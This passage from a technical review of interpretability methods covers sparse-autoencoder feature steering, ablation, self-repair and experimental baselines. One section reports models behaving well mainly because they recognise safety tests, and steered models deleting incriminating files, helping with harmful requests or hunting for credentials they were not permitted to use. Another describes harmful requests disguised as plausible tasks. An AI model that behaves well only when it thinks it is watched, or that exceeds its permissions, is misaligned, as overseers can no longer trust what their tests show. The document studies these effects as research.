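In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started with a probe, a direction in the activations of Gemma-2-9B that distinguishes true statements from false ones. They ranked SAE features by how closely their decoder directions align with the probe, and separately by the derivative of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Ablating 16 features from both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random features. When they ranked features on half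 the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12% versus 8.5%. Alignment with the probe is therefore a weak guide to which features affect the model's answers, but better than picking at random.

Some scores predict part of a feature's behaviour without any intervention. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) asked how much steering a feature needs to produce a fixed effect. Their predictors measure how crowded the dictionary is around the feature's decoder direction, and can be computed without running the network. The absolute rank correlation with the required steering strength reached 0.55 on Gemma-2 models and 0.27 on Llama-3.1-8B, but weakened in deep layers. These predictors help a researcher find features that respond to steering, but they don't indicate what the response will be.

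In one example outside language, features' activations do predict the effects of steering them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited images to turn a green traffic light red, or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded which SAE features in a driving model responded most. Amplifying those features directly tended to change the braking in the expected direction. However, the plot covers only the most responsive features, and the test measures only braking, which each edit should obviously affect. A language model can use a feature for green in many different ways, so it is much harder to predict the effect of steering that feature from knowing when it is active.

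## Intervention strength and the shape of the response

Most intervention tests set a feature to a single new value and check whether the network's answer changes. Researchers can instead repeat the test at many strengths and plot the effect against the strength, which gives a dose-response curve. The curve shows the direction of the effect, its size per unit of intervention, and whether stronger interventions always have larger effects. It can also reveal a threshold below which little happens and a point beyond which the network no longer produces sensible output.

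Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of steering factors "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". They used negative factors because zeroing often did too little, and when they injected a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often used activations well above its typical level. Testing two strengths is not enough to determine the shape of the response. For example, the "say _A" supernode needed a factor of −5 instead of −1. Since −5 changes the activation three times as much as −1, the two results would fit either a straight line or a threshold between the two strengths.

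### Why zeroing a feature may do little

A weak effect may be what the graph predicts. If the right answer leads by 5 logits and a feature contributes 1.2 of them, ablating the feature does not change the model's answer. A weak effect needs explaining only when it is smaller than the feature's contribution in the graph.

If removing a feature has little effect, the dictionary may have missed part of the mechanism. When an error node carries the same information as the feature, later neurons may respond almost as strongly after only the feature is removed. The intervention's layer range may also end too early to remove everything a cross-layer feature writes. Later layers may compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Or the hypothesis may be wrong, as with the "green" feature that Goel and colleagues found active on a question about grass but irrelevant to the answer.

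Lindsey and colleagues draw a related distinction. A direct effect may be real but overwhelmed by mechanisms that the graph missed, while an indirect effect may not exist in the original network at all. A single weak result looks the same in both cases, so telling the explanations apart takes further measurements:

| Explanation | Likely curve | Measurement | Result that supports the explanation |
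|---|---|---|---|
| Missing features | Shallow, then steeper | Remove the feature, the error vector, and both | Removing both does more than the separate effects added together |
| Range too short | Straight but shallow | Keep the factor and move the end layer | The effect grows towards the prediction |
| Self-repair | Shallow, perhaps steeper later | Freeze the later components suspected of compensating | The missing effect returns |
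| Wrong hypothesis | Flat near a factor of 1 | Push equally hard in an unrelated direction | The unrelated push does about as much |

If the researcher freezes every later MLP, this removes the predicted indirect path along with the compensation. The researcher therefore has to leave the features on that path free to change.

### A result that looks like confirmation

Suppose that, according to the graph, a feature contributes 1.2 logits to the answer. If the effect is proportional to the change in activation, a steering factor of $M$ should change the logit by

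$$\Delta = (M - 1) \times 1.2$$

The measured values below are invented.

| Steering factor | Predicted change | Measured change | Share of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 | −0.3 | 25% |
| −1 | −2.4 | −0.7 | 29% |
| −5 | −7.2 | −4.0 | 56% |

Removing the feature lowers the answer's logit by only 0.3, a quarter of the contribution the graph predicted on this prompt. A researcher who ran only the last test would not see how large this error is, because that test gives an effect in the right direction and more than half the predicted size.

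The curve also bends. Each unit of the factor changes the logit by about 0.35 between 1 and −1, and by about 0.83 between −1 and −5. Extending the first result in a straight line would give a change of −1.8 at −5. Intervening on too few layers should still have produced a straight line, so it can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps later layers compensate for small changes but can't fully compensate for large ones, or perhaps an intervention this strong lowers the logit by disrupting the network. Runs at −2 and −3 would show where the bend begins, and freezing the components suspected of compensating would help decide between these two explanations.

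A circuit can also predict a response that isn't a straight line. In the earlier example of a chain of three features, A excites B, B excites C, and C supports the answer. Multiplying A's activation by $M$ gives an output effect of $4.8M - 1.2$ when $M$ is above 0.25. At or below 0.25, C is off and the output effect is 0. The chain therefore predicts a rise of 4.8 when A's activation doubles, but the same fall of 3.6 at factors of 0, −1 and −5. If the measured fall kept growing as the factor went from 0 to −5, the stronger effect would count against the chain.

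A researcher can predict the curve by running the local replacement model at each strength and letting its features switch on and off. The prediction is most reliable for small changes, because the replacement model's errors in magnitude accumulate over later layers.

### Small steps and large steps

An edge in an attribution graph describes what happens near the prompt's own activations. Multiplying a feature's activation by 0.9 or 1.1 tests this most directly. But a small change can't show what happens when the feature is absent, because other features may switch on only after a larger one. Multiplying by 0 tests that, and it keeps the feature within its natural range, since most features are inactive on most text.

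Multiplying a feature's activation by a negative factor, or raising it above its maximum on real text, takes it outside its normal range. The original network's neurons then receive inputs that training may never have shaped them to handle. A strong effect this far outside the normal range shows that the feature's direction can control the output, but it is weak evidence that the network was using the feature as the graph describes.

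### Self-repair

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured self-repair in GPT-2 small, using a circuit that other researchers had already documented. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three main attention heads help to write that name. Removing all three lowered the correct name's lead over the other only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The drop of 0.28 alone would therefore make the three main heads seem unimportant.

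To test whether the backups caused the recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads again and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the unmodified run. The lead fell by a further 0.57. They also developed a way to find backups without knowing them in advance, by measuring how much more damage ablating each head does once the main heads are gone. Freezing the eight highest-ranked heads lowered the lead by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied a lot.

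When Gong and colleagues held normalization at its original values, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so rescaling by normalization was not the main cause of that growth.

The eight backup heads were already contributing 0.57 in the unmodified network, and their contribution grew as the researchers removed one, two and then three main heads. This looks more like a gradual response than a switch, although the paper describes backups as dormant until something activates them.

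Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for a gradual response in general. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether a statement was true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to a range of values:

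$$a(\lambda) = m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

Here $m$ is the average of the neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. The neuron keeps its normal value at $\lambda = 1$, has the same value on both statements at $\lambda = 0$, and takes its value on the partner statement at $\lambda = -1$.

Setting a neuron to zero can be an odd intervention on this scale. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to 0 corresponds to $\lambda = -4$ for the true statement, which is far past the false statement's value, and to $\lambda = 4$ for the false statement, which exaggerates the signal for "false" instead of removing it. Dictionary features are less prone to this problem because they are normally 0, but it can still arise when a feature is active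 on both prompts and the difference between the two activations carries the information.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 other directions, such as later neurons, supported the correct verdict at each dose. They had chosen these directions because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They fitted a line to each:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

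The constant "own" is the part of the direction's contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the direction's link to them. A reliable link appeared in 68 of the 81 directions, of which 16 reinforced the core neurons and 52 worked against them. The researchers call the 52 opposing directions counterweights. In the unmodified network, a counterweight subtracts from the core neurons' effect. When an ablation removes the core neurons' signal, the subtraction stops, which looks like a repair.

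Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of each direction's range of response, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The researchers acknowledge that the test doses lie between the fitted ones, so the test shows that the response is smooth but doesn't rule out a gentle curve. The response levelled off beyond −1.

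They also tested the GPT-2 circuit, where seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach responded linearly, all of them as counterweights. Gong and colleagues report that removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Either a switch or a linear counterweight would produce an excess, because a removed backup can't offset the loss of the main heads. Only interventions of intermediate strength can distinguish between the two.

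A counterweight is active on the unmodified prompt, so an attribution graph built with a good dictionary should show it as a path with a negative effect, and the graph's predictions should already account for it. A backup that switches on only after an ablation is missing from the graph. The two would also change the dose-response curve differently. A counterweight makes the whole curve shallower within the natural range, and if the counterweight levels off outside that range, the curve becomes steeper there. The invented measurements above follow this pattern.

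Both studies leave a gap for anyone testing a replacement model, because neither ablated dictionary features. Gong and colleagues removed whole attention heads, and Ahmad and colleagues mostly changed neurons on one kind of question with a one-word answer. Tests of attribution graphs also usually freeze the attention patterns, and the "Aunt Sally" experiment suggested that this can hide some of the self-repair.

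A simple way to look for self-repair is to read the prediction twice, just after the intervention and again at the end. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) did this with models that make predictions from tables of data. Skipping some layers made the immediate prediction much worse but barely changed the final one. In one model, TabPFN 2.5, however, skipping early layers usually caused lasting damage. The first reading is less reliable in language models, because the final output matrix often decodes middle layers poorly.

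### Curves that peak or reverse

Outside the natural range, strengthening the intervention often stops helping. *DifFRACT* found that intervening on the same features had no effect, moved an object, or ruined the picture, depending on the intervention factor. When steering language models with SAE features, *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found that the number of answers that changed as intended generally rose with steering strength up to a point and then fell.

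The coefficient that works best can also depend on how the vector was built. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 10 with steering vectors, which are directions computed from pairs of contrasting examples rather than taken from a dictionary. Vectors built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while those built from more examples kept improving at higher coefficients and broke down later. A comparison at a single coefficient could therefore favour either kind of vector.

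*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three different shapes for five traits in one model:

- For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with strength until a sharp collapse.
- For eagerness to use tools, medium strengths made performance worse. Higher strengths first disrupted the model's formatting and then produced a new, stable pattern of behaviour.
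- For persistence and attitude to risk, more strength only suppressed the model's usual habit of asking the user. No strength produced an alternative.

Testing tool use at a medium strength would have suggested that the direction was merely harmful. How well a linear probe could read a trait from the activations didn't predict the trait's response curve either. Steering failed for attitude to risk, whose probe had an $R^2$ of 0.795, but worked for deference, whose probe had a lower $R^2$ of 0.737.

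The paper also concludes that the breaking point depends on a push's direction as well as its size. In its example, the autonomy vector tolerates a multiplier of 3, while the deference vector collapses at 3. But the deference vector is 2.7 times as long, so the same multiplier gives a much larger push, and size alone might explain the difference.

Curved responses make it hard to summarise an effect in one number. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) notes that a fitted slope and an effect measured at one strength agree only if the response is linear and proportional, a condition its own data do not meet. A ratio of slopes also becomes misleading once one curve reaches a ceiling. The paper instead compares how far apart the curves lie along the strength axis. For example, if one feature needs a factor of 2 to change a logit by half a point and another needs a factor of 6, the comparison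 still makes sense even if both curves later flatten.

### A full curve with both signs

Some researchers have published sweeps in both directions. For example, Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* plots measures of social bias for factors from −5 to 5. A more carefully controlled example comes from medicine. In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) trained a small two-layer transformer on the diagnosis histories of about 500,000 participants in UK Biobank, a health research database, to predict diagnoses hidden from it. They then trained an SAE on each layer and steered three features, associated with asthma in spring, acid reflux alongside gastritis, and appendicitis at a young age.

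For each feature, they took 128 people who had the relevant diagnosis and hid it. They also took 128 people whose records didn't contain that diagnosis, matched by age, calendar year and length of record, and hid a different diagnosis. At the hidden position, they changed the network's activation $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha\, q\, \frac{d}{s(h)}$$

where $d$ is the feature's decoder direction and $s(h)$ converts between the SAE's scale and the network's. The unit $q$ is the 75th percentile of the feature's activations on training data, leaving out zeros. The dose $\alpha$ ran from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.05, which gives 81 doses, and the same people were in the test at every dose.

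In this design, one unit is always a strength that the feature often reaches. An ordinary steering factor of −5, by contrast, is a small push for a barely active feature and a very large one for a strongly active feature. The researchers kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and at a dose of 0 the output matched the unmodified network's almost exactly, so inserting the SAE didn't itself affect the result.

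At a dose of 1, all three directions raised the score of the matching diagnosis, and at −1 they lowered it. In the controls, adding the directions also raised those scores for people whose hidden diagnosis was something else, so the effect wasn't specific to the context that the feature's label describes.

On the negative half of the curve, the dose pushed the network in the opposite direction instead of switching anything off, because all three features were already inactive once the diagnosis was hidden. The curves show the effect of pushing along these directions, but not whether the network was relying on the features. The reflux feature is also in the last layer, where no MLP remains to respond, so its curve can't reveal self-repair. Antal and colleagues picked the features by hand as illustrations. They had no attribution graph, so they had no predicted slope to compare with the measured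 one.

### What to fix before the first run

A test of a circuit could combine this design with a prediction from the graph. The researcher would need to specify the unit, the range, the layer and the expected curve in advance.

Intervention strength should be expressed relative to the feature's natural activations, because raw coefficients don't transfer between dictionaries. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) uses coefficients from −180 to 300 on Gemma-2-9B, a much wider range than on Llama 3.1-8B, and warns that the scales aren't comparable because the SAEs normalize activations differently. For an active feature, the steering factor is a reasonable unit if the report also gives the feature's activation on the prompt and its usual range.

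The strengths tested should include several between 0 and 1, some moderate amplification, and a few values outside the natural range to find where the response becomes nonlinear or breaks down. Morise found that stronger steering generally made the model's questions fit the intended type better but eventually made them less fluent, and the decline began earlier for two of the seven types. The best strength for one feature may therefore be too high for another. Researchers who search for the best strength should use different prompts for the search and the final test.

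Changing the layer can change an intervention's strength unnoticed, even if the coefficients stay the same. When Khan and colleagues used the same set of coefficients at two layers of Gemma-2-2B, the intervention was about 2.5 times as strong at layer 24 as at layer 22, because the residual stream is larger there. They think this is why the steered text lost its coherence at layer 24. With a cross-layer transcoder, the clamped range also has to end at the same layer at every strength. Otherwise, part of the response curve's shape may come from the choice of range.

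Finally, the researcher should record the change expected at each strength and how large an error would count as a failure. In the invented example, the predicted change at a factor of 0 was −1.2 logits. With a tolerance of 0.5 logits either way, the measured change of −0.3 would have failed the test before anyone tried a factor of −5.

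## Off-target effects, baselines and misleading successes

An intervention can change the answer exactly as a graph predicts and also ruin the network's ability to do arithmetic. Whether this damage is evidence against the graph depends on what the researcher claims the graph explains.

### Changes that the hypothesis doesn't predict

An off-target effect is a change that the tested hypothesis doesn't predict, so the same change can be off target for one hypothesis and on target for another. Suppose a researcher suppresses the Texas features from the Dallas prompt, and the network also stops answering "Texas" when a user asks which state Houston is in. The Houston result supports the hypothesis that these features represent Texas, but counts against the hypothesis that they only help to look up capitals.

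The case studies checked for off-target effects mainly in the other supernodes of the same diagram. For example, suppressing "Dallas" left "say a capital" mostly unchanged. A fuller check would also measure later features outside the diagram, repeat the intervention on unrelated prompts, and test general ability and fluency. Unrelated prompts are a weak test of ablation, because most features are inactive on most text and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. They are a much better test of steering that adds a fixed vector at every token.

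Side effects usually grow with the strength of the intervention, so raw counts of disturbed features can mislead. A feature that raises a logit by 2 and disturbs 40 later features may be more selective than one that raises it by 0.1 and disturbs 10, because the second would need a far stronger intervention to raise the logit by 2.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured side effects for 300 SAE features in each of four language models. Duan added each feature's decoder direction at the last token of many contexts, including some where the feature was strongly active and some where it was inactive. Two measures summarise the result:

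$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos\left(\Delta_i, \bar{\Delta}\right)\right|, \qquad C = \frac{N}{E}$$

Stability, $S$, measures whether the feature has the same kind of effect in every context. $\Delta_i$ is the change in all the logits in context $i$, and $\bar{\Delta}$ is its average over the $n$ contexts. $S = 1$ means the effects all lie along one line. Collateral spread, $C$, measures how widely the effect spreads. $N$ is the average number of later features, out of a fixed panel, whose activation changes by more than 0.05, and $E$ is the average size of the change in the logits.

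Duan then tried to predict these measures from statistics that need no intervention, such as how crowded the dictionary is around the feature's decoder direction, which other features tend to be active with it, and how strongly the feature writes directly to the logits. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.59 with a version of stability that keeps the sign of each cosine, and of 0.38 to 0.63 with the number of disturbed features. The best single predictor of that number was crowding in GPT-2 small and the direct effect on the logits in Llama-3.1-8B.

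In a more practical test, Duan ranked unseen features by predicted cleanliness, then steered the top and bottom groups (25 to 32 features each) in new contexts.

| Model | Stability, clean group | Stability, messy group | Spread, clean group | Spread, messy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 | 0.450 |
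| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 | 0.281 |

Only GPT-2 small improved on both measures, and its difference in spread isn't significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Llama, choosing clean features cut the spread by about a quarter. When Duan repeated the Llama experiment with a dictionary four times as large, the predictions still worked, but the ranking now improved only stability.

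The low stability in the two larger models, about 0.2, may matter more than the differences between groups. When stability is that low, a feature's average effect poorly predicts its effect in any one context, so testing a feature on a single prompt gives little information about its effect on the next. The models' raw values aren't strictly comparable, though, because Duan used a coefficient of 1 everywhere, which produces a different amount of steering in each dictionary.

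Spread also differs from off-target change because it counts every later feature that changes, including those that a circuit predicts should change. In the chain where A excites B and B excites C, steering A should change both B and C, so a feature at the centre of a real circuit would seem to have many off-target effects by this measure. A researcher with a graph could remove the predicted changes from the count and report the rest.

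### Lost ability and collapsed text

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured side effects on a larger scale while trying to make a language model refuse harmful requests. They wrote 900 harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks, such as a money-laundering question from someone claiming to manage a film's crowdfunding campaign. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the model they tested, complied with about 90% of them.

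Their method, REINS, lets the model begin a harmful answer, finds the SAE features that most support this beginning, and sets them to zero. It also increases the activation of features that are active when the model writes refusals. A gated variant first checks whether the prompt looks harmful and leaves the model alone if it doesn't. Ding and colleagues compared REINS and this variant with interventions on random features and with their own versions of three steering methods from 2024 and 2025. All figures in the table are percentages.

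| Method | Harmful | Collapsed | Refusal | Other safe answer | Collateral effect | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 90.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Random features | 90.4 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Refusal-SAE | 65.0 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 13.7 | 6.2 | 40.0 | 48.0 |
| SAE-SSV | 78.4 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 5.6 | 38.7 | 48.0 |
| CorrSteer-A | 43.7 | 20.3 | 23.7 | 12.3 | 16.6 | 42.0 | 46.3 |
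| REINS | 26.3 | 2.7 | 63.7 | 7.3 | 26.4 | 35.1 | 45.4 |
| REINS with gate | 26.7 | 2.3 | 62.7 | 8.3 | 0.1 | 40.0 | 49.9 |

MMLU-Pro and GPQA test general knowledge and reasoning, and the collateral effect measures unintended changes to the model's outputs. The 25-point drop in harmful answers with Refusal-SAE is misleading, because most of it came from nonsensical outputs and the model refused less often than before. Since nonsensical outputs also lower the count of harmful answers, any measure of a suppressed behaviour needs a separate count of broken outputs.

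REINS mostly produced real refusals, but it somewhat reduced general ability. Accuracy on GPQA fell from 40.0% to 35.1%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the drop removes about a third of the model's margin over guessing. CorrSteer-A scored 2 points above the unmodified model on the same test, so differences of that size are probably noise.

The gate removes nearly all of these side effects by not intervening on harmless prompts. It does not make the features more specific. This hardly matters for a practical tool, but the row without the gate is the relevant one for understanding what the features do.

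### Comparisons and rival explanations

A baseline is useful when it removes a particular rival explanation, and different baselines remove different ones.

| Comparison | Rival explanation | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal size | Any disturbance this large would change the answer | Later layers may barely read a random direction |
| Random dictionary feature | Any direction from the dictionary would work | Ablating an inactive feature does nothing |
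| Equally active feature | Changing any active feature would work | The chosen feature may belong to the circuit too |
| Active feature that the graph ranks low | The graph's ranking is uninformative | Low-ranked features are often weakly active |
| Direction found without the dictionary | A simpler method would find the same control | It may act by a different route |
| Plain prompt | Steering works like mentioning the concept | A prompt changes every layer at once |

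Interventions are equal in size only if the added vectors are, since the same steering factor produces a much smaller vector for a weakly active feature. The control features in *DifFRACT*'s reflection experiment may have had this problem.

The random features in REINS probably had a more extreme version of this problem. Their collateral effect was only 1.0%, compared with 26.4% for REINS, so they hardly disturbed the model. Random features are mostly inactive on any given prompt, and setting an inactive feature to zero has no effect. The comparison shows that inserting the SAEs doesn't cause refusals by itself, but it is weak evidence that a disturbance as large as the one REINS produced wouldn't cause them.

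The number of controls matters too. A feature that is no different from ten random ones will still have the largest effect 1 time in 11. A researcher who tries 20 promising features and reports the best should compare it with the best of 20 random ones, because the best of 20 would usually beat the average random feature by luck alone.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

Anthropic's models often recognise that they are in a safety test, and they may behave well only because of this. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an attempt to suppress this recognition inside the model, with random controls for comparison.

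The main test used 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said in more than 80% of them that the scenario looked like a test, and it never misbehaved. The researchers then suppressed directions related to evaluation awareness. Some were SAE features, such as one for "fake or suspicious content". They computed others by subtracting the model's activations on one description of its situation from those on a contrasting description.

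Every direction made the model mention testing less often. Some also produced misbehaviour, usually in 1–5% of scenarios and at most in 8–9%. Ten random SAE features, scaled to the same size, reduced the mentions less and produced no misbehaviour. This is good evidence against the idea that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. The SAE features and contrastive directions also agreed, which makes the result less likely to be an artifact of the dictionary.

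The control doesn't show what the directions represent. Anthropic says they may mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, in which case suppressing them would directly weaken both. The researchers think this less likely, because neither the contrasting descriptions nor the features' activating examples mention good or bad conduct. They also note that in one transcript the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it, and that the steering may simply have impaired its reasoning. The comparison with random features doesn't rule this out, since directions the model uses heavily could impair it more than random ones of the same size.

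The effect also varied between tests. In a set of 50 research-sabotage scenarios, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent (one or a few cases). In a financial-crimes test, it stayed at zero.

Anthropic also tested whether the features' activations predict misalignment without steering. The researchers took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, excluded those that mentioned testing, and used the activations to predict which of the rest were misaligned. The predictions were better than chance but weak. Suppressing a direction can therefore have a clear effect even if the direction explains only a small part of the behaviour's ordinary variation.

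The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview uses a different control. Anthropic built its awareness directions from contrasting prompts, and its control directions in the same way from pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These controls resemble the tested directions more closely than random vectors do, because they also represent a real difference between two sentences. The researchers steered at about the highest strength that kept odd or degenerate outputs negligible, which partly addresses the concern about impaired reasoning.

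In an early version of the model, suppressing the awareness directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly helping users with harmful requests. The controls had smaller or insignificant effects. Deception scores also rose slightly, but Anthropic traced this to small shifts in the grader's ratings, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

Another experiment in the same card shows why a single outcome measure isn't enough. In one transcript, the model was searching for login credentials it had no permission to use. Suppressing a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching, and so did moderately amplifying it. Measuring only the rate of searching would have missed that the two interventions changed the model's behavior in different ways. With the feature suppressed, the model didn't consider the forbidden approach and did the task by ordinary means. Amplifying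 it made the model more likely to declare the task unsafe and refuse.

### Methods that need no dictionary

Comparing a dictionary feature with a direction found without a dictionary tests whether the dictionary adds anything. *AxBench* (2025) made many such comparisons and reported in its subtitle that "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". On the steering scores that Arad and colleagues later compared with their own, asking for the concept in the prompt scored more than five times as high as the benchmark's SAE features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

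Part of the gap came from how the features were matched to concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled SAE features with a supervised method. On the same benchmark, these features performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. Together with the gains that Arad and colleagues got from filtering, this suggests that the dictionaries contained better features than the original comparison used, and that labels found without supervision are a poor way to find them. Jørgensen and Hansen add that successful steering may not require very sparse SAEs, whereas Wang and colleagues found the closest link between interpretability and steering among the sparsest ones.

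None of this shows that a circuit is wrong. A prompt can be a better way to make a model talk about coffee even if a coffee feature has exactly the effect shown in a graph.

A plain prompt can also serve as a baseline when an experiment injects a concept. In the rhyme experiment, injecting "green" at the newline made lines end in "green". The network may have been planning its rhyme there, or the injection may work like writing "green" just before the line. Running the poem with the word inserted would show how much of the effect a mention can produce. If the line ended in "green" just as often, the injection would be weak evidence of a plan. Injecting "green" at other positions had no effect, which counts against the mention explanation but doesn't show what a mention at the newline would do.

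### What to put in a feature's place

Ablation replaces a feature's activation with another value, which may be zero. The choice of value determines what the experiment measures. Three invented features illustrate this. For simplicity, each affects the answer's logit in proportion to its activation.

| Feature | Activation here | Average on similar prompts | Activation on a contrasting prompt | Logits per unit |
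|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Y | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Z | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

| Feature | Change with zero | Change with the average | Change with the contrasting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | −1.2 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Z | −0.5 | −0.25 | +1.5 |

Setting a feature to zero shows what the answer would lose without it, and X matters most because it is always active. Setting it to its average shows the effect of what is special about this prompt, and X no longer matters. Setting it to the contrasting value shows the effect of what distinguishes this prompt from one alternative, and Z now has the largest effect, in the opposite direction. Zero and the average are almost the same for a feature that is inactive on nearly all text, so the choice between them matters most for features that are often active.

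The weight of an edge in an attribution graph, $a_s w_{s \to t}$, is the predicted effect of setting the source to zero. If the researcher sets the source to another value $a'$, the matching prediction is $(a_s - a')\,w_{s \to t}$. Comparing the original edge weight with the effect of setting the source to its average would make a correct graph look wrong.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured how large this problem can be in flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring follows a map of the real fly's neurons. The model has only 604 types of connection between its cells, so Dhawan could ablate every one, using several replacement values, in ten trained versions of the model and for two motion-detecting behaviours.

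Dhawan also predicted each effect from derivatives, using versions of the calculation designed for different replacements. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects for each behaviour.

| Replacement assumed by the prediction | Replacement used in the experiment | First behaviour | Second behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 |
| Zero | Average from other films | 0.190 | 0.062 |
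| Average from other films | Average from other films | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| Zero | Signal from the other behaviour's film | 0.279 | −0.033 |
| Signal from the other behaviour's film | Signal from the other behaviour's film | 0.813 | 0.762 |

The same kind of prediction ranged from excellent to nearly useless, depending on whether it used the same kind of replacement as the experiment. Mismatched predictions still separated the 20 most important connections from the rest fairly well, so the mismatch mostly affected the ordering of the full list. But the three kinds of replacement shared only about six of their top 20 connections. A claim that a component is "among the most important" should therefore specify the replacement value.

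Replacing a signal with its average can also leak information. Dhawan tried replacing a connection's signal with its own average over the film shown to the model. That average still depends on which way the film moves, so it passes on part of what the ablation was meant to remove. Dhawan then searched for small circuits that could reproduce the model's responses while everything outside them stayed at these averages. In 16 of 20 searches, a handful of connections seemed to be enough. Only 3 of those 16 circuits contained any path from the model's light-sensitive cells to its output, so the other 13 relied on information about the film leaked by the averages. With zeros instead of averages, no search succeeded within 60 connections.

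Averaging a language feature over the tokens of the tested prompt could leak information in the same way. Taking the average from other prompts avoids this.

A lenient success criterion can also produce misleading circuits. Dhawan looked for small sets of cell types that preserved the direction preferences of each model's motion-detecting cells, and found them in six of the ten models. This criterion allowed responses of any strength. When Dhawan also required each response to be between half and twice its normal size, only two of the six sets passed.

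### A pathway that the network doesn't use

A direction can track a concept, change the answer when a researcher pushes along it, and still have no role in how the network produces the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen in a form of activation patching where researchers copy an activation's component along one direction from one prompt to another.

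Two directions in activation space are enough to produce a misleading success. Activations differ between prompts along a disconnected direction, but this difference has no effect on later layers. A change along a dormant direction would affect the output, but activations never vary along it on ordinary prompts. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, and has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 on both prompts, and later layers add it to the answer's logit. The network distinguishes A from B elsewhere.

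Suppose we now copy from A to B only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The difference between their activations, A minus B, is (2, 0), and its projection onto the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this projection to B's activation gives (0, 1).

| Activation in the run on B | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | −1 | 0 | 0 |
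| Everything copied from A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the part along (1, 1) copied | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Only the part along (1, −1) copied | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Copying only the diagonal part of the activation changes the answer, but copying the whole activation does not. The first result would normally suggest that the diagonal represents the difference between A and B. Here it occurs only because the diagonal combines one coordinate that differs between the prompts with another that affects the output.

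Ablation doesn't expose the problem. If a dictionary had a feature with decoder direction (1, 1) and activation 1 on A, ablating that feature would change A's activation from (1, 0) to (0, −1) and lower the logit by 1, so the feature would seem necessary.

A dictionary trained to reconstruct activations should rarely learn such a feature, though. The feature's decoder writes to the second coordinate, where the real activation is always 0, so training would penalise it. If the dictionary learned the feature anyway, the reconstruction on A would be (1, 1) instead of (1, 0), and the error vector would be (0, −1). In the attribution graph, the feature would raise the logit by 1 and the error node would lower it by 1. Researchers can look for this kind of cancellation as a warning sign before they intervene.

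### The reply and a later measurement

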